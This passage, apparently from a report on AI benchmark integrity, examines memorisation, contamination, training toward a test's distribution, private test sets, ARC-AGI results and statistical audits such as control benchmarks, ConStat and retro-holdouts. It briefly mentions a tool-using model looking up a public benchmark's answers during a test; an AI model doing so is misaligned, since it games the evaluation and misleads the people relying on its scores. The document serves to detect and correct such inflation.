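New questions can expose memorisation clearly. Soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, the programmer Horace He tried it on some of the easiest problems from the competition site Codeforces. It solved ten out of ten older problems and none out of ten recent ones, as Truong, Wang and colleagues recount in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* If the two groups had been equally hard for the model, its ten successes would all have been on older problems only about once in 185,000 trials. The drops on the newly written GSM1k problems were much smaller, at most 8 points.

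Forecasting contests can use test data that doesn't exist yet. In the Optiver contest mentioned earlier, the public scores became nearly perfect while the private scores, which came from stock prices recorded after submissions closed, barely improved. Nobody could have leaked those prices or tuned a model to them, so the private scores fairly estimated how well the models forecast that period. But the protocol allowed contestants to train on as many earlier prices as they could get, which is training toward the test distribution.

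Refreshing a benchmark means repeating this exercise, and it makes scores harder to compare over time. If one model scores 70% on the March questions and another scores 75% on the June questions, the June questions may have been easier. To compare the two, the evaluator has to run the older model on the June questions, which is impossible if its developer has withdrawn it.

In the invented example with ten question types, the targeted model would keep its high score under all three protocols as long as the new questions were of the two types it had practised.

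### Secret questions and a published design

Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answers, the marking rule and the formula that turns individual marks into a score. The design states what ability the test should measure and gives the evidence that it does. They recommend keeping the content private and publishing the design, so that outsiders can judge whether the test measures the right thing.

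One model for a secret test is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps its current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades. Stanford's HELM, by contrast, publishes nearly everything, including the questions and the models' answers.

Publishing a test's detailed specification helps outsiders assess the test, but it also helps developers generate practice questions for it. Truong and colleagues say little about this drawback. Their case for secrecy is mostly about memorisation and leaks, which secret questions do protect against.

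They count the weights in the scoring formula as content and would keep them secret, which could discourage narrow preparation. They discuss an economic model by Ederer and colleagues (2018) in which an employer tells a worker that one of two sets of weights will determine the reward, without saying which. The worker has to spread effort across several tasks. Under certain assumptions, including that the worker dislikes risk, this can work better than any fully open scheme. In the ten-type example, a developer who knew only that the test would cover two of the ten types would have to prepare for all ten.

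### Do private benchmarks last longer?

A benchmark is of little use for ranking the best models once they all score about the same, which researchers call saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it for 60 language benchmarks. For each one, they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n)

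saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index approaches 1 as the top scores get closer together. On a benchmark with 10,000 questions, top scores of 92% and 90% give an index of 0.78, which counts as high, while scores of 92% and 86% give 0.16.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. The 56 public benchmarks and the four private ones had similar results, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that benchmark creators should not rely on secrecy alone. The researchers wanted to test whether public benchmarks saturate faster, but they measured how closely the top scores were bunched at one point in time, which doesn't show how quickly they became bunched.

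Four private benchmarks are also too few to support much of a conclusion. If two of the four were saturated, for example, a 95% confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%. Secrecy could make saturation much more or much less common without the difference showing up in this study.

The index also has a weakness, because it can be high even when a test clearly separates the models. Its formula divides by √n, where an ordinary standard error would divide by n, to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. In the example with 10,000 questions, the index is high even though the two-point lead is nearly five ordinary standard errors. When Akhtar and colleagues used n instead, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation band, out of five.

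If private and public benchmarks saturate equally, that would be evidence against contamination as the main cause, because contamination should affect public tests more. The cause could still be targeting, real progress or both, since a model can approach the top score on a secret mathematics test by getting better at mathematics or by practising on thousands of similar questions. Targeted training may also produce some of the real progress.

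Akhtar and colleagues favour the explanation that benchmarks saturate because developers repeatedly optimise for the same fixed target over a long period, but they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the relationship with age was not statistically significant. When they analysed all the factors together, age and test size had the most consistent effects. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to resist saturation better than others of similar age.

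### ARC-AGI's secret puzzles

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so memorising old solutions shouldn't help.

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes the four sets of puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025. Two sets are public, with 1,000 puzzles for training and 120 for evaluation. The third has 120 "semi-private" puzzles, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models over the internet. The fourth has 120 fully private puzzles, which determine the final ranking of a Kaggle competition where entries run on isolated machines.

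Developers have always been free to train on ARC-AGI's public puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 after training on the public training set, according to a statement by François Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. Chollet called the result a surprising and important increase in ability. Because the test puzzles were secret, we know that o3 hadn't simply memorised their answers, but we don't know how much training on the public ones helped.

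Competitors also make their own puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team in that year's Kaggle contest, NVARC, relied heavily on synthetic data and scored 24.03% on the private set. The runner-up, which used a new model architecture, scored 16.53%. NVARC also trained its model briefly on each test puzzle's examples before answering, so the result doesn't show how much the synthetic puzzles contributed.

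Puzzles in the same format as a benchmark can still come from a very different distribution. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes a collection of 91,193 synthetic puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-2. Their median input grid had 750 cells, compared with 361 in the public evaluation set. The output grid had the same shape as the input in 10.2% of the synthetic pairs and 69.8% of the real ones. Models fine-tuned for ARC solved 30% to 33% of the real evaluation inputs in single attempts, but three to five of 30 synthetic puzzles. The larger grids probably made the synthetic puzzles harder, so the lower scores don't cleanly measure how well ARC skill transfers.

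### ARC Prize's evidence of overfitting

The best commercial model verified by ARC Prize scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025. By November 2026, the top score was 95.8%. ARC Prize suspects that models had practised for this kind of test, and its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how that could work. A developer has a model invent and solve more puzzles, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the successful reasoning, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, few possible rules would be entirely new to the model, even if it had never seen a test puzzle.

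ARC Prize believes something like this has happened with leading models. Its published evidence is a passage from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles store colours as numbers, and the model correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This strongly suggests ARC material was in the training data. But the public puzzles and many discussions of them are on the internet, so the passage doesn't show that Google generated any synthetic puzzles or that practice raised the score. Chollet and colleagues say they can't determine whether the overfitting was deliberate or measure its effect.

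Comparing public and secret scores doesn't settle the question either. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a puzzle-solving system that its developers tuned on the public evaluation set. It scored 76.1% there and 72.9% on the semi-private set, which they take as a sign of limited overfitting. With 120 puzzles in each set, the margin of error on the 3.2-point difference is about 11 points. Even a precise comparison would mainly reveal tuning to particular puzzles, because practice on the general style of ARC-AGI-2 should raise both scores.

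### A private set unlike the public one

ARC Prize responded by designing the secret part of its next test to differ from the public part. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player receives no instructions and has to discover the controls, rules and goal. The test has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games and 55 fully private games. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help less.

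The designers checked the games for overlap and considered two too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The scoring also rewards quick learning. A model that needs 100 moves on a level where a typical successful tester needs 10 scores (10/100)², or 1%, on that level.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. Developers can prepare for specific public games, though the separate private set should make this much less useful. They can also prepare for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training on thousands of synthetic lookalikes. Keeping the test games secret doesn't prevent this general preparation, because the grid, the controls and the general idea are public. ARC Prize therefore says its official leaderboard will focus on systems without special preparation, but this is difficult to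 enforce when developers don't disclose their training data.

The paper gives an example of how unevenly specialised preparation can help. Researchers built a harness, the software that connects a model to the games, while working with three public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize takes such results as clear evidence that performance on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. However, neither game was among the three that the paper lists as targets, so the example seems to show that the preparation helps on some unfamiliar games but not others.

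### How ARC-AGI-3 scores rose in 2026

At launch, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. By September, a model had scored 99.9%, but much of that rise came from a change in the test setup.

ARC Prize's standard setup gives every model the same simple interface. After each move, the model loses its private reasoning and keeps only its visible notes. OpenAI objected that its products don't work this way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after the company let the model retain its reasoning and summarise old material when it ran out of room. ARC Prize defended the standard setup as the fairer way to compare models, according to The Decoder, but it now reports results from both kinds of setup.

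The difference was large for OpenAI's next major model, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows:

| Model on the semi-private games | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 0.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The 37-point difference between Astra's two scores can't come from training, because the same model produced both. The fairest comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol uses the standard setup, where the score rose by 55 points in two months. Memorisation probably doesn't explain a gain this large on secret games. Practice on similar games could have contributed, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI trained Astra on any. ARC Prize considers the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, though not proof of human-level general intelligence. With the adapted setup, Astra needed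 fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Other developers soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists November scores of 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. The page's score for GPT-6 matches the one from the adapted setup, so the November scores probably shouldn't be compared with the July ones.

The same page shows that models with similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 can score very differently on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the older test and 2.6% on the newer one, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.4%. Heavier preparation for the older test could explain this, but so could a real difference in ability, because the newer test's games also require a model to explore and to remember what it has learned over many moves.

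### What secrecy and renewal cost

Outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes. OpenAI found that some tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct programs, and it could do so because the benchmark is public. If a private benchmark has the same fault, only its owner can notice, and developers who complain about a low score can't point to the faulty question.

Secrecy also weakens each time an evaluator tests a closed model. The evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's servers, and Truong and colleagues point out that the developer could record them and later use them in training. ARC Prize acknowledges this risk for its semi-private sets. Scale AI, which sells training data and runs the private SEAL leaderboards, tries to exclude models that may already have seen the questions. An evaluator could instead run a model on isolated machines, but only if the developer hands it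 over.

Scale AI both sells data and runs tests, which creates another difficulty. Truong and colleagues warn that the data it sells to clients may share patterns with its tests. A client could then benefit from distribution targeting without knowing anything about the test, and a rival that buys data elsewhere would be at a disadvantage. ARC Prize also has a possible conflict of interest because five AI labs sponsored the development of ARC-AGI-3. When ARC Prize announced the sponsorships, it set up an independent academic panel to audit its testing.

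New tests are expensive to make and may not stay difficult for long. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tried 414 candidate games on 486 paid participants to choose the final 135. Less than six months after launch, a model with the adapted setup had almost reached the maximum score.

Some evaluators try to keep a benchmark difficult by searching for questions that the latest models get wrong. Developers then train on those questions, the evaluators look for new failures, and the cycle repeats. Akhtar and colleagues recommend this kind of updating as one way to extend a benchmark's life. But the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* page reports a proof that progress in such dynamic benchmarks can stall after a few rounds, though the proof doesn't show that every one will.

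Choosing questions that a particular model fails can also distort rankings. Suppose two models each solve 80% of a large pool of questions but make different mistakes. If the evaluator keeps only the questions that the first model fails, that model scores zero on the new test, while the second may score well.

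## How can an evaluator measure and correct for distribution targeting?

An evaluator can estimate the effect of distribution targeting by giving the model a control benchmark, a second test of the same ability that the model's developer had little reason to prepare for. If the model does much better on the original benchmark than its control score predicts, targeting is one possible explanation. For the comparison to be convincing, the evaluator also has to account for differences in difficulty and format, and usually needs more than a thousand items in each test. Even then, the comparison only shows how well the gain carries over to one other test. To learn about a wider target domain, the evaluator has to sample many kinds of task.

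### An audit in five steps

1. Choose a control with questions from a different source and in a different style. Models should score well above chance on it and well below 100%. TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, was too hard for Olmo.
2. Find reference models that could not have targeted either test, such as models trained before both came out, and run them on both.
3. Use their results to work out which benchmark score normally goes with each control score.
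4. Run the suspect model on both tests under the same conditions, along with an earlier version if there is one. Compare its gain on the benchmark with the gain that the control predicts.
5. Look for other explanations, and repeat the comparison with a second control.

Suppose reference models that score 50% on the control average 55% on the benchmark, and those that score 60% average 66%. A developer's old model scores 50% on the control and 55% on the benchmark, and its new model scores 60% and 88%. The gain on the control predicts a benchmark gain of 11 points. The actual gain was 33 points, which leaves 22 unexplained. The Inflation Score would be 23 points, because under that measure a point on one test counts the same as a point on the other.

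Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test. It calculates

excess = B − H(C),

where B is the model's benchmark score, C its control score, and H(C) the benchmark score expected from a model with that control score. To find H, the method ranks the reference models on each test, matches the scores at equal ranks, and fits a smooth curve through them. It then repeats the calculation on random resamples of the questions and the reference models, to see how large an excess chance could produce. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the control, which corresponds to an expected 37% on the benchmark. It actually scores 72%, an excess of 35 points.

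ConStat can use three kinds of control: reworded test questions, new questions imitating the benchmark, and a different benchmark for the same task. Only the last is likely to reveal targeting that raised accuracy across the benchmark's whole distribution. Dekoninck and colleagues validated the method on 61 models that they deliberately trained on test questions or reworded versions of them. With new questions as the control, ConStat detected 60 of the 61, and its estimates closely followed the true score inflation. They did not run an equivalent check with a different benchmark as the control, so it is less certain how accurately the method measures targeting.

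In Dekoninck and colleagues' largest result, Microsoft's small model Phi-2 scored 58.9% on GSM8K, 39 points more than predicted from its score on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. But GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while they ran MathQA so that the model had to answer with a single token naming its chosen option. They suspect that this difference, rather than inflation, explains the gap. A control that allowed written reasoning would have been a fairer test.

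ConStat used 20 reference models from well-known developers, any of whom might have targeted the benchmarks too. The excess therefore measures how much more a model has gained than the reference models have, and it would be zero if every developer had targeted GSM8K equally. Reference models that predate both tests avoid this problem, but they are usually much weaker than the model under audit.

A model with tools may also look up a public benchmark's answers during the test, which would produce an excess without any special training. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) recommends cutting off network access, removing answers from the test environment and reading the records of each run.

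### Retro-holdouts

A retro-holdout is a new test set that researchers build to resemble a secret portion of an old public one. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) made one for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. They wrote the questions without help from language models, using randomly chosen originals as patterns. They imitated only questions that TruthfulQA's creators had not filtered with GPT-3, because that version of GPT-3 is no longer available.

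The new set had to pass four tests of similarity:

- Three models whose training predated TruthfulQA had to find both sets about equally hard.
- A small language model trained to tell the sets apart had to do no better than chance. It was right 53.7% of the time, which is statistically compatible with 50%.
- The questions in each set had to resemble one another about equally, according to an embedding model.
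- People who saw two original questions and one new one had to be unable to pick out the new one. They succeeded in 31.3% of 230 attempts, against 33.3% for guessing.

Haimes and colleagues then ran 20 models on both sets. Some scored up to 16 points lower on the new questions. GPT-4 dropped 11.1 points and GPT-3.5 dropped 13.1. The computing cost less than $1,000, but writing and revising the questions took experts a lot of time.

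Passing the four tests doesn't prove that the sets are equally hard. The difficulty comparisons had uncertainties of about 3 to 8 points, so they could have missed a modest difference. The older models were also weak, and weak models may not reveal a difference between the sets' hardest questions. Haimes and colleagues illustrate this with a young pupil who takes two mathematics exams, one covering every school year and the other replacing the later years with university material. The pupil might score the same on both, although an older student would find the second much harder.

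Haimes and colleagues applied the same tests to the 50 questions then available from GSM1k, the newly written counterpart to GSM8K. A classifier could tell them from GSM8K questions slightly better than chance, so part of the drop in models' scores on GSM1k may reflect a change in style or difficulty.

A good retro-holdout can expose contamination and test-set reuse, because any advantage tied to the old questions disappears on the new ones. But it may miss distribution targeting, because practice on questions in TruthfulQA's style should raise scores on both the old and new questions. Comparing the two halves of MuSR also missed distribution targeting.

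Testing a model on both a retro-holdout and a control benchmark helps distinguish contamination or reuse from targeting. If the model does worse than expected on both, contamination or reuse is a likely cause. If it does as well on the retro-holdout as on the original benchmark but worse than expected on the control, targeting becomes more plausible.

### How many items an audit needs

To plan an audit, the evaluator decides which gap is worth detecting and how often to detect it. Let d be that gap, and p₁ and p₂ the expected accuracies on the two tests. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power), each test needs

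n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

items. With both accuracies near 70% and d = 0.05, this is 7.85 × 0.42 / 0.0025, or about 1,320. GSM8K's test set has exactly 1,319 problems, so it is just large enough, but the control has to be as large. With two tests the size of HumanEval, at 164 problems each, the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect would be about 14 points.

Auditors often want to know whether one model's gap is larger than another's. That comparison involves four scores instead of two, so it needs twice as many items if their errors are independent. When both models answer the same questions, however, they tend to fail on the same ones, and much of that shared variation cancels out. The variance of the difference falls in proportion to 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the models' results. At r = 0.5, pairing halves the number of items. (A worked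 example in Miller's paper on error bars puts the saving at a third, but the paper's own formula gives a half.)

| Comparison, for a 5-point difference near 70% accuracy | Items per test |
|---|---|
| One model's gap between two unrelated tests | 1,320 |
| Difference between two models' gaps, independent errors | 2,640 |
| Difference between two models' gaps, same questions, r = 0.5 | 1,320 |
| One model's gap between original and rewritten questions, r = 0.5 | 660 |

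The last row applies to tests such as Factory-GSM, where each question is paired with a rewritten version. These tests need fewer items, but they can only show whether the model depends on the features that the rewriting changes.

Asking each question several times also helps, because a model may get it right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Under Miller's formula, a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, can reliably detect a difference between two models of about 13 points with one answer per question, or about 7 points with ten. These figures assume a particular mix of easy and hard questions, and repeating questions cannot make up for having too few of them.

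These sample sizes are minimums. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the true standard error is twice the assumed one, the audit needs four times as many items.

Auditing more models also produces more false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an audit of 100 honest models would wrongly flag about five. ConStat's audit of its reference models corrected for this by limiting the expected share of false alarms among the models it flagged. Correcting for multiple comparisons can matter a great deal. When *evalci* reanalysed a public comparison of models with such a correction, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

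### Holding out whole task distributions

To cover a wide target domain, an evaluator can hide whole distributions instead of individual items. For school mathematics, the evaluator might list 2,000 combinations of textbook, year group and question format, draw 200 at random, and write five new problems for each one drawn. Each combination is a distribution, and the model's average score on the new problems estimates its accuracy across all 2,000.

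The model's score on each hidden distribution lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies as it did to items, with the number of distributions m in place of the number of items:

τ = √(ln(2/δ) / 2m).

At 95% confidence, the margin is about 43 points for m = 10 and 10 points for m = 200. This includes the error from having few items in each distribution. The actual error is usually smaller, because the margin allows for the worst case, in which a model solves everything in some distributions and nothing in others.

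A more typical case shows why extra items can't replace extra distributions. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of the model's accuracy between distributions, σ_w² the average variance between items within one, and n the number of items in each. Then

standard error = √(σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mn)).

Adding items shrinks only the second term. Suppose average accuracy is 70% and σ_b is 15 points:

| Distributions | Items in each | Total items | 95% margin of error |
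|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 9.7 points |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 9.3 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 3.4 points |

Using a hundred times as many items barely reduces the margin, while spreading the original thousand items over 200 distributions cuts it by almost two-thirds. In the invented example with ten problem types, a random draw of three types would always include at least one that the developer had not trained on.

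Real benchmarks group their items in similar ways. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error tripled, so the test was about as informative as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. *Schema* (2026), a study of AI agents that explore unfamiliar environments, counts 183 levels in ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games. The levels of a game reuse its mechanics, so a worst-case margin should be based on the 25 games (27 points) rather than the 183 levels (10 points).

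*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) tests software controllers that decide when an AI agent should act and when it should hold back. The controllers showed a stable advantage across 120 different splits of 82 task families, but on 89 new families the advantage was zero to four decimal places. The splits measured how much the result depended on the way the researchers divided the original 82 families, but not how it would change with different families.

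The 82 families had also been used throughout development, so reuse may have contributed to the apparent advantage. The limits on test-set reuse also apply to hidden distributions, with m in place of n. With 200 hidden distributions, testing 100 models fixed in advance instead of one raises the worst-case margin from 10 points to 14. With ten distributions, it raises the margin from 43 points to 64. Feedback that influences later models can increase the error further, and for a useful guarantee Thresholdout would need far more distributions than anyone is likely to build. A practical rule is to release only an overall score, as seldom as possible. Once a developer has seen the format of a hidden distribution, the evaluator should replace the whole distribution, because the developer would expect new items of the same kind.

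### Who should define the family?

The margin of error describes accuracy across the listed family, so the list has to represent the tasks the score's readers care about. A developer shouldn't write the list alone, because the developer could favour the kinds of task its model handles well. A hospital or regulator could describe the work it has in mind, and an independent evaluator could turn that description into a list, with a weight for each kind of task and a rule for sampling tasks. Both should agree on these choices before anyone sees a score.

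New distributions are becoming easier to make. In *GDPevo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to build groups of business tasks, each with its own simulated company records and hidden rules. The agents produced 12 new groups in under two days, bringing the total to 24. If those groups were random draws from a family, the worst-case margin would be 28 points. At the same pace, reaching 200 groups would take about another month.

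The family those groups represent is harder to identify. GPT-5.5 built all of them, starting from scenarios in existing benchmarks. The process accepted a group only if a trial agent scored roughly 40% to 60% without practice and improved by about 10 to 30 points with it. The groups are therefore a sample of what this process makes and accepts, which may differ a lot from business work in general.

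The software is also public, so a developer could target the distribution of the whole family by generating thousands of similar groups and training on them. This would bring real improvement on the readers' own tasks if the family matched them well. Otherwise, there would again be a transfer gap, now between the family and the target domain.

### Common ability scales

Evaluators can also look for suspicious scores without building a new test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting 1,324 published or internal scores to

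expected score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (not the benchmark distribution), and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If C is 2.5, D is 1.5 and α is 1.2, the expected score is 77%. A model that scores 92% has a residual of 15 points, which might justify a closer audit.

In data from Ho and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different abilities. It is even weaker evidence that they target particular benchmarks, because a model that is unusually good at programming should score higher than expected on a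 programming test even if its developer never targeted that test.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes this assumption by giving every model and question a position on a two-dimensional map. The closer a model is to a question, the more likely it is to answer correctly, after allowing for the model's overall performance and the question's difficulty. The map can show which questions a model answers better than expected, but the advantage may come from targeting or from a broader strength in the subject.

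A suspect score can also distort the capability estimate used to check it, so an auditor should leave that benchmark out of the estimate. This doesn't help if the developer has targeted most of the benchmarks, because the estimate would still be too high and the model's scores on the untargeted benchmarks would look low by comparison.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits a similar kind of statistical model to 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks and notes that this can flag response patterns that suggest cheating. A model that fails many easy questions but solves several very hard ones may have seen the hard ones before. Targeting is less likely to leave such a pattern, because if practice raises performance evenly across a benchmark, the answers look like those of a more capable model.

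Most of these scales depend on which models and questions enter the calculation. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by rating what each question demands. A language model rates each question on 18 written rubrics, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a subject, with levels from 0 to 5 or above. An evaluated model's profile then shows which levels of demand it can handle.

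In a test on 15 models and 63 tasks, the ratings predicted success on individual questions from new benchmarks better than methods based on embeddings or fine-tuning. One rubric rates how unusual a question is, because a model may find a familiar type of question easy for reasons unrelated to the ability being measured. But that rating is a guess about what is common in general, so an evaluator can't use it to tell whether a particular developer trained on 100,000 questions of an otherwise rare type.

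### Disclosing synthetic data

An auditor could interpret an unusually high score more easily if the developer disclosed how it made its training data. A useful disclosure would include the model that generated the data, the seed documents or questions, the benchmarks whose format the data followed, the number of items, and whether test scores influenced what the developer generated next. When the Soofi S team published its training data, outside users found reworded GPQA questions that the team had missed.

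Angulo and colleagues propose that each published score come with a form covering five kinds of information that can inflate it: the test items themselves, the documents behind them, later news of the correct outcome, training on the same pattern of question, and answers found during the test. They argue that a private test set addresses only the first. For example, a held-out medical question based on a published case report is easier for a model trained on that report.

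The form requires evidence about training on the same pattern. Before scoring the model, the evaluator chooses changes to the questions that shouldn't affect the ability they test, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant extra clause. The evaluator then reports the model's scores on the original and changed questions, with margins of error. This doesn't require access to the training data. But a developer who generates varied questions in the benchmark's style might train the model to handle these changes. The two scores would then be close even if the gain didn't transfer to a different benchmark.

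Current disclosure is poor. Angulo and colleagues examined 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. Only 8% fully reported a check for this kind of training, and none covered all five routes. These figures are rough because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed. On the form, respondents can answer "unknown" and are asked why, which distinguishes a developer who is withholding information from an evaluator who never checked. Nobody can verify the answers from the form alone, so a false one might go unnoticed.

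### Choosing a protocol

The protocols address different problems, so an evaluator may need several of them:

| Protocol | Problem it addresses | Main cost | What a developer could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control benchmark, matched for difficulty | Gains that don't transfer to a related test | Over 1,000 items per test to detect a 5-point gap, plus suitable reference models | Target the control as well |
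| Retro-holdout | Contamination and test-set reuse | Expert time to write and match the questions | Train on more questions in the same style |
| Rewritten questions | Dependence on wording, names or settings | Checking that each rewrite tests the same ability | Train on similar rewrites |
| Thresholdout or other limits on feedback | Test-set reuse | A large test set and control of every scoring run | Measure progress on public questions of the same kind |
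| Secret or newly written questions | Contamination | Regular writing, and less outside checking of secret questions | Practise the known format and topics |
| Train-before-test | Unequal preparation in model rankings | Computing time and permission to train each model | Refuse that permission |
| Many hidden task distributions | Poor transfer across a defined family of tasks | Up to hundreds of distributions, with replacements after use | Train on the whole family, which helps users if it matches their work |
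| Common ability scale | Unusually high scores on one benchmark | Little, where many scores already exist | Target many benchmarks at once |
| Disclosure of synthetic data | Missing information about how the model was trained | Record-keeping and loss of commercial secrecy | Leave out or misreport sources |
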